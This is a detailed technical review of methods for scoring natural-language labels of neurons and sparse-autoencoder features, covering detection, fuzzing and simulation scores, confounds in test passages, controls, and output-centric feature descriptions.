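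EleutherAI also found that Llama 3 70B failed badly at rejecting the wrongly marked passages, even though the wrong marks were random and should have been easy to spot. EleutherAI suggested that the task might be too hard for the model. A low fuzzing score can therefore come from a weak scorer as well as from a bad label. A score can also be too high, because the way a pipeline crops and marks its passages can reveal the answer to a scorer that ignores the label, as Chen found.

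### A worked example

According to the credits of OpenAI's paper, Leo Gao found a "don't stop" neuron and was the first to notice that the labels were too broad. A score can hide this mistake. In a simplified version, a feature has an activation of 10 on "stop" when it comes after "don't" and 0 everywhere else, but the explainer misses the condition and writes the label "the word stop".

Take two test passages, "please don't stop now" and "we stop at noon", and count "don't" as one token:

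| | please | don't | stop | now | we | stop | at | noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from the label | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The average is 1.25 for the real activations and 2.5 for the predicted ones. The three sums in the formula come to 75, 87.5 and 150, so

$$r = \frac{75}{\sqrt{87.5 \times 150}} \approx 0.65.$$

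In detection, the scorer predicts that the component is active in both passages because both contain "stop". Only the first prediction is correct, so the balanced accuracy is 0.5, no better than guessing.

Now replace the second passage with "we eat at noon". The label is exactly as wrong as before, but the scorer no longer makes any mistakes:

| Label | Non-activating passage | Simulation score | Detection |
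|---|---|---|---|
| "The word stop" | We stop at noon | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| "The word stop" | We eat at noon | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "Stop after don't" | We stop at noon | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "Stop after don't" | We eat at noon | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Only the passage with an inactive "stop" separates the correct label from the overly broad one. EleutherAI-style fuzzing would also miss the problem. It would mark "stop" in the first passage as the correct example, then mark another word in the same passage, such as "please", as the incorrect one. A scorer given the broad label "the word stop" would judge both correctly.

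A label can also be too narrow, and to catch this, the activating passages must cover everything the feature responds to. Suppose the feature is also active on "stop" after "won't", but the label is "stop after don't". If the test contains "please don't stop now", "they won't stop now" and "we eat at noon", the scorer misses the second passage, so the simulation score falls to 0.67 and the balanced accuracy to 0.75. The non-activating passages must still include near misses to catch a label that is too broad.

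EleutherAI describes simulation scoring as biased towards recall, the share of real activity that the label predicts, at the expense of precision. The correlation itself has no such preference. If activations are simply on or off, and both real and predicted activity are rare, the formula reduces to

$$r \approx \sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}},$$

which treats both kinds of error alike. The bias comes from the passages. Suppose that one "stop" in ten follows "don't" in ordinary text. The label "the word stop" then has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1, and its score over a very large random sample would be about 0.32. On a few top passages and a few random ones it could easily be 1, because the random ones are unlikely to contain "stop" at all.

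### Finding better non-activating passages

Adding more random passages doesn't help much. If "stop" occurs once in 10,000 tokens, then 100 random passages of 32 tokens contain it 0.32 times on average, and nearly three in four such test sets won't contain it. Even if one of the 100 passages does, the label "the word stop" has a balanced accuracy of 0.995. Paulo and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

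One way to get near misses is to take them from similar features, because features with nearly the same direction often respond to related text. A passage that activates a similar feature but not the one being labelled is a much harder test than a random passage. EleutherAI tried this in 2024 but put the results in an appendix, because its method did not properly handle features that are active together. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of labels were not precise enough to tell similar features apart.

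EleutherAI also suggested making near misses by editing activating passages. A researcher could replace the active token with a synonym that does not activate the feature, or keep the token and have a language model rewrite the words around it. Changing "don't stop" to "must stop" would expose the mistake in the worked example. After each edit, the researcher has to run the subject model on the new text to check whether the feature is inactive there.

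### Generating test text from the label

Instead of looking for near misses, a researcher can have a language model write text that fits the label and see whether the component responds. SASC (Summarize and Score), which Atkinson and Feucht describe, is an early version of this for text. A helper model first writes a label from the short phrases to which the component responds most strongly. It then writes new text to fit the label, and the score is

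$$\frac{\text{mean response to text that fits the label} - \text{mean response to unrelated text}}{\text{standard deviation of the response}}.$$

A score of 1 means that the component's average response is one standard deviation higher on text that fits the label than on unrelated text, which in practice comes from a large general corpus. The method needs only a number for each piece of text, so its developers could also use it on recordings of human brain activity, where the "component" is a small region of the brain. CoSy, a method from 2024, also scores labels by the response to generated data.

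In EleutherAI's version, the model writes ten passages that ought to activate the feature, and the score is the number that do. In a test of 300 labels for GPT-2 features, a significant fraction did not yield activating passages. EleutherAI could not tell whether the labels had left out necessary context or the model was bad at writing the passages.

In the worked example, this test would probably catch the broad label. A model asked for sentences with the word "stop" might write "the bus will stop here", and the feature would stay inactive. But if the model happened to write "don't stop" every time, the label would pass. The test cannot catch a label that is too narrow. A model asked for "stop after don't" will never write "won't stop", so the test never checks the half of the feature's behaviour that the label leaves out. Generation is therefore a useful addition to tests on natural text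 but cannot replace them.

### Surprisal and embedding scores

Surprisal scoring does not ask the scorer any questions. It rests on the idea that a correct label should make activating passages easier to predict. The scorer is a base language model, one trained only to predict text. For each passage $x$ and label $z$, Paulo and colleagues calculate

$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde z),$$

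where $\tilde z$ is the uninformative description "Various unrelated sentences". The difference is the amount by which the label raises the passage's log-probability. They then measure how well this number separates the two groups of passages, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen activating passage has a higher value than a randomly chosen non-activating one, so guessing again gives 0.5.

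This should work well for labels about a subject such as banking, because knowing the subject makes many words in the passage easier to predict. It probably works less well for labels about grammar or punctuation, which hardly change a model's predictions of the text. Paulo and colleagues believe their current version could be improved.

Embedding scoring treats the label as a search query. A small model turns the label and each passage into a list of numbers, and the score is the AUC obtained by ranking the passages by their similarity to the label. The model has 400 million parameters, and one with 7 billion did not do significantly better. Because it takes so little compute, embedding scoring can cover many more passages than the other methods. However, it measures general similarity in meaning, and a feature can depend on a single word that has little to do with what the passage is about.

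### Where the scores disagree

Paulo and colleagues scored the same 800 labels in all five ways and calculated how closely the rankings agreed (a Spearman correlation of 1 means that two scores put the labels in the same order):

| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
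| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

The pattern makes sense. Fuzzing and simulation both depend on which tokens are active, while detection, embedding and surprisal depend on which passages are. A label can do well at one and badly at the other, and three features of Gemma 2 9B show how:

- A feature in layer 8 has the label "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" (shortened). It scores 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer just has to see whether the marked text is a link. In simulation, it has to guess which parts of the link are active, and the label gives no help with that.
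- A feature in layer 24 has a label about logical operators and conjunctions that add information. It scores 0.73 on simulation, because the scorer correctly picks out "plus" in a sentence about installation costs. It scores only 0.43 on embedding, because a sentence about installation costs does not resemble a description of conjunctions.
- A feature in layer 16 has a label about words that connect clauses or indicate movement. It scores 0.74 on embedding and 0.04 on simulation. Most of the activating passages do mention motion, but the scorer picks the wrong words. In one passage it chose "waited" and missed the real activation in "three months to close down".

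The five scores do little to test whether a label predicts differences in activation strength. Detection and fuzzing ignore strength by design, and simulation measures it on a scale that outliers can distort. Zhang and Wang propose a ranking test called DAME. The scorer sees three passages, one from the low, middle and high ranges of the feature's activation, and must rank them by activation strength using only the label. It gets credit only if the whole order is right, which would happen one time in six by guessing.

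Zhang and Wang tested DAME on 80 artificial features, each with a correct label and a false one that was right about when the feature was active but swapped its middle and high activations. DAME gave the correct label a higher score for all 80 features, the simulation-style score did so for 67, and the yes-or-no scores did so for at most 22. The false labels contain exactly the kind of mistake DAME was designed to find, so the test doesn't show that DAME is better overall. But it does show that detection and fuzzing can miss serious errors about activation strength. Such errors matter less for a feature that is effectively on or off, as Paulo and colleagues assume most are, than for one whose weak and strong activations have different meanings.

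### What the scores cost and when to use them

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each:

| Score | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 3.1 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all-at-once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
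| Simulation, token-by-token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Most of the input is instructions and examples that don't change between prompts, so a provider that charges less for repeated text would lower these costs. Embedding scoring is far cheaper still, at about $50 per 100,000 features.

The cost gap between simulation and the cheaper scores may be larger than the Llama column suggests. Claude and Llama gave similar fuzzing and detection scores to the same labels, but Claude gave higher simulation scores, which suggests that simulation needs a stronger model. Paulo and colleagues therefore think it fairer to compare the cost of fuzzing with Llama, $676, to the cost of simulation with Claude. Claude's all-at-once price applies only if the provider supplies the probabilities that method requires, and its token-by-token price is more than 300 times the cost of fuzzing with Llama.

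Some scores are also more stable than others. Van der Ben and colleagues reworded labels without changing their meaning. On Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, the intraclass correlation (near 1 when features keep their scores) was 0.86 and 0.93 for simulation and 0.82 and 0.93 for detection, but only 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing. Fuzzing scores depend so much on wording that they are a poor basis for judging a label's meaning, and the researchers advise against using fuzzing alone. When they drew different activating examples instead, simulation had the lowest correlations, slightly below zero. Detection was the most stable overall, though its scores also depended heavily on which examples were drawn.

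Embedding scores are good enough to find clearly bad labels in a first pass over a large dictionary, but they are less suitable for choosing the best labels because they are insensitive to individual tokens. Detection is the best single score for routine use. It makes sense to add fuzzing because the two together cost less than $1,300 per 100,000 features with Llama, and because fuzzing, though unstable, agreed best with human ratings in the tests of Paulo and colleagues. A high fuzzing score with a low detection score suggests that the label has the right tokens but lacks context, while the reverse suggests that it has the right subject but the wrong tokens.

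Simulation is worth the compute for a small number of components where the exact tokens and strengths matter, such as a feature that a researcher plans to study in detail. It needs a capable scorer and enough passages to include both ordinary and strong activity. If only the order of strengths matters, a ranking test like DAME may be enough.

The standard tests are not strict enough for someone who wants to use a label to find where a feature is active in new text. The non-activating passages should include near misses, taken from neighbouring features or edited text. Generated passages can provide a further check on whether the label is too broad. Measuring precision on text where the feature is as rare as it will be in use would also help.

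When comparing two dictionaries or two explainers, researchers should use the same scorer and test passages, because smaller scorers give lower scores to the same labels. They should also repeat the test with several draws of passages. In simulation scoring on Pythia-160M, van der Ben and colleagues found that the draw of passages accounted for 59 percent of the variation in scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7 percent.

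## Checking whether the scores can be trusted

The obvious check on a score is to see whether people agree with it. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 labels on 700 passages, with at least five passages per label. For each passage the raters chose one of four grades, from a label unrelated to the text (1) to one that describes the activation of the tokens (4). The researchers averaged the grades for each label and compared the resulting ranking with the rankings from the automatic scores:

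| Score | Spearman correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

With only 81 labels, fuzzing's lead over simulation and detection could easily be due to chance, but the gap between these three and the other two is too large for that.

The ratings show that the better scores track what readers find convincing, but they can't establish that a label is accurate. The top grade only makes sense for a passage in which the feature is active, and a rater who sees only such passages can't notice that a label is too broad. A rater who compares the label "the word stop" with "please don't stop now" could reasonably give the label a 4 even if it is too broad. The top grade also refers to the active tokens, which probably favours fuzzing, since that test marks them too.

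A rank correlation also doesn't measure how high the scores are. If an easy test raised every score by 0.2, the correlations in the table would stay the same.

### How well a rule can score without the label

In an October 2026 preprint, Chen looked at how high a score someone could get while ignoring the label. The main data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features with their labels and scores. For 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small, Chen collected 1,001 stored fuzzing runs, nearly all by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B.

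The activating passages in these runs are 17 tokens long, and the software crops them around the feature's strongest activation. In 91 percent of them, that activation is on the ninth token, the middle one, so the ninth token is nearly always marked. In the non-activating passages, the software marks randomly chosen positions, but it resets its random-number generator every time, so the marks keep landing on the same positions and almost never on the ninth.

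This allows a very simple rule, which accepts the passage if the ninth token is marked. The rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the label and the text.

There is a complication. Neuronpedia does not store which tokens were marked, so Chen had to rebuild the marks from the software's code, and had to infer which version of the code Neuronpedia had used. A wrong guess would change the positions of the marks in the non-activating passages. Chen therefore repeated the calculation with those marks spread evenly at random, and also tried a rule that uses only the number of marks:

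| Scorer or rule | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language models with the label | 0.838 |
| Middle token marked, marks rebuilt from the code | 0.979 |
| Middle token marked, non-activating marks placed at random | 0.880 |
| Number of marks only | 0.969 |

The figure of 0.880 follows from assuming that the marks are placed at random. Non-activating passages have 3.6 marks on average, so about a fifth of them would have a mark on the middle token, and the rule would wrongly accept those passages. Under this assumption, the rule beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is no better than chance.

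The result for the number of marks is more reliable because it doesn't depend on where the marks are. Activating passages have only 1.9 marks on average. The software marks just the stronger activations in these passages, but it bases the number of marks in non-activating passages on all active tokens, including weak ones.

Chen also gives a limit on what any such rule can achieve. If $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the distributions of marks in activating and non-activating passages, then a rule that uses only the marks has

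$$\text{BA} \le \tfrac12\bigl(1 + \text{TV}(P_+, P_-)\bigr).$$

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 1 when the marks always reveal the answer and 0 when the distributions are identical. When they are identical, every such rule scores 0.5. Researchers could make them identical by giving each non-activating passage the marks of a randomly chosen activating one. Chen proposes this fix but has not built or tested it.

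Delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released, also has this problem. It no longer centres its passages by default, but its current version marks the 25th of 32 tokens in every non-activating passage. On passages that Chen built with delphi, a rule based on that position scored 0.978. Delphi had also shown the explainer 10 of the 50 activating passages that it later used for the test. Newer Neuronpedia runs for Gemma 2 2B use longer passages in which the peak can be anywhere, so the middle token is almost useless as a clue (0.552). A rule based on the number of marks still scored 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models, though this result comes from only 27 runs for 12 features.

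### The same problem in simulation scoring

OpenAI's published files for its top-and-random tests list the five passages that activate each neuron most strongly first. For 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL, Chen predicted activity on every token of the first five passages and no activity on the other passages. These predictions scored 0.227 on average, while GPT-4's predictions from the labels scored 0.160.

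GPT-4 did not see the passages in that order, so it can't have used this trick. Chen also came up with the rule after looking at the data. Still, the comparison shows that a simulation score of 0.2 proves little on such a test set, because a scorer can reach it without knowing which tokens are active.

To separate the two kinds of success, Chen splits the simulation score into

$$r = r_w\sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)} + r_b\sqrt{B\hat B}.$$

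Here $r_w$ is the correlation within passages, after subtracting each passage's average, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the passage averages. $B$ and $\hat B$ are the shares of variance that lie between passages for the real and predicted activations, respectively. The $r_w$ term is the part of the score that comes from finding the right tokens within passages, and the $r_b$ term is the part that comes from finding the right passages. Predicting each passage's true average activation for every token in it would give a score of $\sqrt{B}$, which averages 0.288 on OpenAI's neurons.

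### Do the scorers read the label?

A label-free rule can score well even if language models don't follow it. If the scorers on Neuronpedia had relied on the middle token, they should have scored above 0.838. In a smaller set of 50 features, Chen found only 16 passages per scorer where the middle token pointed to the wrong answer, and the scorers got most of them right. Their accuracy was somewhat higher on features where the number of marks revealed more about the answer (a correlation of about 0.3), so they may have used that number.

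A more direct test is to shuffle the labels, so that the scorer gets another feature's label. Chen did this for 49 features, using 64-token passages from ordinary web text, cropped so that the peak could be anywhere. The scorers were Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, and the open model Llama 3.1 8B.

| Scorer | Simulation score with the right label | With a shuffled label |
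|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |

Both models used the labels. Rules that always predict activity at the same position scored at most 0.015 on these passages, so the models could no longer use cropping as a cue. Most of Jev's score (0.285 of 0.331) came from finding the right tokens within passages.

Researchers need the label-free rule as well as the shuffled labels, because shuffling checks the scorer but not the passages. A scorer that follows the label it is given will do badly with a wrong one even if the marks reveal the answer, so a low score with shuffled labels doesn't show that the test is sound.

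The risk is greater for scorers trained on flawed passages. Chen trained a small model to predict active tokens from Neuronpedia's passages and labels, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without labels scored 0.438. On the passages from ordinary text, the version trained with labels scored 0.193.

If the flaw raised all scores equally, they could still be used to rank features. Chen tested this with Jev on the same 49 features. Jev's ranking on Neuronpedia's passages correlated at 0.73 with its ranking on ordinary text, and at 0.51 with a ranking based only on how well the middle position predicts activity. By the criterion Chen had set in advance, this did not show that the cue changes the ranking. The average score dropped from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages to 0.331 on ordinary text, but the two sets of passages also differ in length and composition.

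This is only mildly reassuring, because the criterion could easily miss a moderate reshuffling. When Chen tried it on artificial rankings, it detected harm every time only if cropping made up at least 70 percent of the score. The study also covers only one scorer and one SAE, and Chen has not yet released the code. For now, it seems reasonable to use Neuronpedia's fuzzing scores for rough comparisons between features of the same SAE, but not to treat 0.84 as a measure of label quality.

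### Labels that miss something or claim too much

A sound score should fall when a label gets worse. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) brings 19 existing evaluation methods into one mathematical framework and introduces two sanity checks based on this principle. The Missing Labels Test checks whether the score falls when a label leaves out part of what the neuron responds to, and the Extra Labels Test checks whether it falls when a label covers too much. Many common methods fail: top-and-random sampling, recall alone, the AUC, and the difference in mean activation between inputs that fit the label and inputs that don't.

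For example, suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on ten tokens out of 10,000 and 0 on the rest. The AUC here is the probability that a random token that fits the label has a higher activation than a random token that doesn't, counting ties as half.

| Label | Recall | AUC | Difference in means | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits exactly the ten active tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
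| Fits only five of them | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Fits all ten and ten inactive tokens | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Recall does not change when the label covers too much. The AUC and the difference in means hardly change when the label misses half of the neuron's activity, because five active tokens make little difference among almost 10,000 inactive ones. The correlation detects both errors here because its calculation uses all the text. On a top-and-random set, it would often miss the extra tokens, as happened with "the word stop".

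### Networks that have learned nothing

Even a label that correctly predicts a feature's activity may describe something the model did not learn in training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B write and score the labels. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

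In their other control, they kept the trained model but replaced the numbers that represent each token at the input with fresh random noise, so that the same word looked different every time it occurred. The scores fell nearly to chance, which shows that they depend on a word having the same representation each time. A network with random weights still processes "small" in a similar way each time it appears, so an SAE can find a feature for that word, and an explainer can describe it.

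To measure how far features depend on single words, Heap and colleagues used the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token $i$ in its strongest examples. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of zero. In the trained models entropy rises in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In the random ones it is generally lower and does not rise with depth. Only the trained models have features with both high entropy and high scores, meaning that they respond to many different words that fit one description.

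An explainer can make a single-word feature sound much more interesting than it is. In a fully randomised network, the three strongest examples of one feature all contained "Stark", as in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". The explainer labelled the feature as nouns for individuals or entities that possess something or have authority over it. A reader who didn't know the network was random might take this label as evidence that the network represents power.

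The finding has limits. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in their one-layer model. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that SAEs find something beyond what a random network contains. The scores also depend on what researchers randomise. When Paulo and colleagues kept the trained network but used an untrained SAE, the median fuzzing score was 0.55, compared with 0.76 for the trained SAE.

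### Rankings that change with the settings

People often use scores to pick the best features for closer study or for steering. Van der Ben and colleagues found that average scores can look steady while the list of best features changes almost completely. On Pythia-160M, the mean detection score was between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four corpora they tried. To compare the top ten features under two settings, they used the Jaccard index,

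$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. They then divided the result by the value expected from chance. With 250 features, two random lists of ten share 0.4 features on average.

With only the labels reworded, the overlap was more than 40 times chance for simulation and detection on Apertus-8B, but with new activating examples from the same corpus, it was close to chance or below it for both scores on both models. The ten best features from one draw would have been almost entirely different from the ten best from another.

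Differences between corpora are harder to judge, because a feature may be specific to one kind of text. But the Pile and C4, another public corpus, both contain general web text, and their top tens by simulation score still overlapped only 0.68 times as much as expected by chance.

The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of SAE. The largest difference on Pythia-160M was between a standard SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, which learns features at several levels of detail. It was 0.44 standard deviations on simulation but 0.01 on fuzzing. With one corpus and one draw, researchers cannot tell whether a difference of this size comes from the SAEs.

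These experiments covered only one layer of each model and at most 267 features per setting. Their small text samples probably made the rankings less stable.

### Testing the feature without a label

A low score may mean that the label is bad or that the feature has no clear meaning. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) separates these possibilities with a test that needs no label. The evaluator sees five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature with similar strength, and the fifth is an intruder that activates other features but not this one. The evaluator has to find the intruder, which random guessing would do 20 percent of the time.

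The two researchers took the test themselves on 56 features of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They found the intruder 65 percent of the time, and 78 percent of the time when the feature was most strongly active. They were right more than 80 percent of the time on a third of the features, and less than 30 percent of the time on one in seven.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features much as the researchers did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.85. This is higher than the 0.69 for fuzzing in the earlier study, but here Claude and the researchers were doing the same task, which makes agreement easier. Claude mostly did worse than the researchers, so it does not seem to have relied on patterns that people can't see. Weak models don't work as evaluators, though. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, found the intruder only 27 percent of the time.

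Paulo and Belrose also made the task harder by using an intruder passage that activated the same feature at a different strength. Llama 3.1 70B found a weakly activating intruder among strongly activating passages up to 51 percent of the time. If features were either on or off, with one meaning, it should have done no better than chance. This is some evidence that strong and weak activations of the same feature can differ in meaning, and that a label that ignores strength may be incomplete.

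If a feature does well on the intruder test but its label scores badly, the label is probably the problem, and a better explainer or better examples may help. If the feature does badly on both, there may be no simple pattern to describe. The intruder test also has weaknesses. The intruder's marks are on random tokens, so an evaluator might sometimes spot it from the marks alone, much as in Neuronpedia's fuzzing runs. A single-word feature from a random network would presumably pass easily.

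### Controls to report with a score

None of these checks is enough alone, but most are cheap compared with training an SAE. A score is much easier to interpret when researchers report the following with it:

- **Shuffled labels.** Give the same scorer the same passages with labels from other features. The score should fall to about chance.
- **The best label-free rule.** Try rules based on the position of the marks, their number and the order of the passages. The real score should be higher than all of them. For simulation, also report the part of the score that comes from within passages.
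- **Separate passages.** Confirm that the explainer has not seen any of the test passages.
- **Damaged labels.** Remove part of what a good label covers, then add something false to it, and check that the score falls both times.
- **A random network.** Anyone who claims that a feature reflects something the model has learned should run the same pipeline on a copy with random weights, and report how far the features depend on single tokens.
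- **Repeated draws.** Van der Ben and colleagues recommend an intraclass correlation of at least 0.5 and an overlap between top lists of at least twice chance. Comparing the wording of the labels is no substitute.
- **The settings.** Name the corpus and its size, the number of activating examples and how they were chosen, the number of draws, and the exact explainer and scorer. State whether each text began with the special token that marks its start. When Chen recomputed Neuronpedia's activations, the median correlation with the stored values was 0.98 with that token and 0.08 without it.
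- **A human check.** Have people take the intruder test on a sample of features, and show them inactive passages as well as active ones when they rate labels.

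## Describing and scoring what a component does to the output

Detection, fuzzing and simulation all test whether a label predicts when a component is active. Even a label that predicts this perfectly does not describe what the activity does to the model's output. Bills and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The label "active on full stops" would be correct whether the neuron's activity made a capital letter more likely at the start of the next word or added one to a running count of sentences.

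Other components have a simple effect but no simple description of what activates them. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. It is active wherever such a word is likely to come next. To explain these activations from the preceding text, an explainer would have to work out why the model predicts such a word, which means approximating much of the model's computation up to that layer. The feature has a detection score of only 0.6, not far above chance. To describe the feature's effect on the output, the explainer only has to identify what the promoted words have in common.

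Sometimes a description needs to cover both what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, show a feature that is active mainly on text about business and competition and promotes the concept of war. Together, these facts suggest that it helps the model write phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

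A label based on inputs might still describe a neuron's effect on the output fairly well. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested this for OpenAI's labels of GPT-2 XL neurons. Suppose the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers run it on "The year after 2000 is", record the activations of neurons whose labels mention years, and insert them into the 2023 run. If the neurons carry the year, the model should now answer 2001.

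The researchers ran tests of this kind on tasks such as converting units, changing verb tenses and naming capital cities. On most tasks, swapping the neurons whose labels scored best for the concept worked about as well as swapping random ones. Swapping neurons chosen by their labels worked somewhat better for numbers. Swapping neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words worked far better than either, so the model contained neurons that mattered for these tasks, but choosing by label missed them. These were early labels of polysemantic neurons, and labels of dictionary features may be more reliable.

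### Reading the effect from the weights

Researchers call the list of numbers that passes through a model's layers the residual stream. At the end, the model compares this list with a vector for every token in its vocabulary. The better the match, the higher the token's logit, a raw score that the model converts into a probability. An active SAE feature adds its own direction to the stream, so a researcher can compare that direction with the vocabulary vectors without running the model at all. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this VocabProj:

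$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

Here $v_f$ is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies before its final comparison, and $W_U$ contains the vocabulary vectors. The result $w$ has one number per token, and computing it takes one matrix multiplication and no text corpus. An explainer, GPT-4o mini, then writes a label from the 50 tokens with the highest numbers and the 50 with the lowest.

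The calculation ignores how later layers process the feature's contribution. This matters less near the end of the model, and VocabProj's labels describe effects better in later layers than in early ones. The method also works poorly for features that can't be naturally expressed in words, such as those that track a token's position.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use the list of promoted tokens as the description, without an explainer. For one feature in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, the list includes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". They counted a list as coherent if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and in their vectors, and if the scores were concentrated on a few tokens. In Gemma 2 9B, an average of 26 percent of features passed this test.

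The exact share depends on the thresholds, which Liu and Deng set by inspecting lists. Their spelling criterion probably rejects some features whose tokens share only a meaning. The pattern across layers is more reliable, since it changed little when they adjusted the thresholds. In Gemma, coherent lists are common in the first and last layers and rarer in the middle. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rises from almost nothing in early layers to more than half in the last.

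The weights can also show what activates a feature. An SAE's encoder determines when a feature is active, so Liu and Deng compare each feature's encoder weights with the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. In Llama, this comparison produces many coherent lists of tokens in the early layers and almost none after the first third of the network. Llama's early features seem to recognise particular tokens, and its late features seem to predict them. In Gemma, which uses the same vectors for input and output tokens, the two comparisons give similar results.

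To check the output lists, Liu and Deng set features to zero on the passages that activated them most. The logit of the feature's top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. Removing comparable features without a coherent list changed it by 0.02 to 0.13. Some difference was inevitable, because they chose the features with coherent lists for their strong match with particular tokens. The experiment adds evidence that later layers don't cancel the effect.

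A feature may have a definite function even when the list of words it promotes is incoherent. Some features mainly change which earlier tokens the next layer's attention heads draw on, and a list of promoted words would not show this.

### Amplifying a feature and comparing the outputs

The alternative is to run the model twice, once normally and once with the feature amplified. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' version, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, then runs it again with the feature's activation fixed at a high value and averages the change in each token's logit. The explainer receives the tokens whose logits changed most. Unlike VocabProj, TokenChange includes the feature's effects through the later layers.

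Paulo and colleagues choose passages where the feature is naturally active and cut each one off at the first active token. They increase the feature's activation at that token, then show the explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, ten such passages with the tokens whose probability rose most. This method should work well for features whose effect depends on context. The "war" feature, for instance, may have a clearer effect after "a bidding" than in the middle of a recipe.

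Both methods build on the older idea of explaining a neuron by the tokens that come next. OpenAI's team tried this in 2023, but according to Liu and Deng the results generally fell short of the baseline. They attribute this to polysemantic neurons, which is one reason to expect better results from SAE features.

### What combining the two sides gained

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels from VocabProj and TokenChange with ordinary labels from activating examples. They used 9,600 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and 2,560 neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each label faced two tests:

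- **Input test.** Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the average activation is higher on the first five.
- **Output test.** The subject model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", at four strengths of amplification, which gives 12 texts. GPT-4o mini sees these alongside two similar sets made by amplifying random other features, and has to pick the set that fits the label. Guessing succeeds a third of the time.

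Labels from examples did better than labels from outputs on the input test but worse on the output test, often by wide margins. For the Llama neurons, labels from examples passed the input test 86 percent of the time, compared with 71 and 74 percent for labels from outputs. For residual-stream features in Gemma, labels from examples passed the output test 49 percent of the time, compared with about 56 percent for VocabProj and 55 percent for TokenChange. So labels from examples contain some information about a component's effect on the output, though less than labels written to describe that effect.

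Combining the two kinds of evidence worked best. On Gemma, the combinations beat the best single method by 6 to 10 percent on both tests. Giving the explainer all the raw evidence at once generally worked better on the input test, while joining the finished labels worked best on the output test. The main exception was the Llama neurons, where the best method on the input test was to write several labels from examples and keep the one with the highest simulation score.

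It may seem odd that evidence about outputs should help predict what activates a feature. The likely reason is that the two are often related. The researchers compared the two labels by hand for 100 Gemma features, using only labels that had passed both tests:

| Relation between the input-side label and the VocabProj label | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Much the same | 41% |
| Different aspects that fit together | 23% |
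| The output side is a broader version of the input side | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

Because of this overlap, output-side labels can substitute for labels written from examples, and they don't require searching a corpus. For residual-stream features in Gemma, labels that an explainer wrote from only the VocabProj and TokenChange evidence scored within 3.5 points of example-based labels on the input test.

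In the output test, a vague label may be enough to pick the right set, because the alternatives come from random features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe the test as fairly noisy, and their methods do not distinguish concepts that a feature promotes from those it suppresses.

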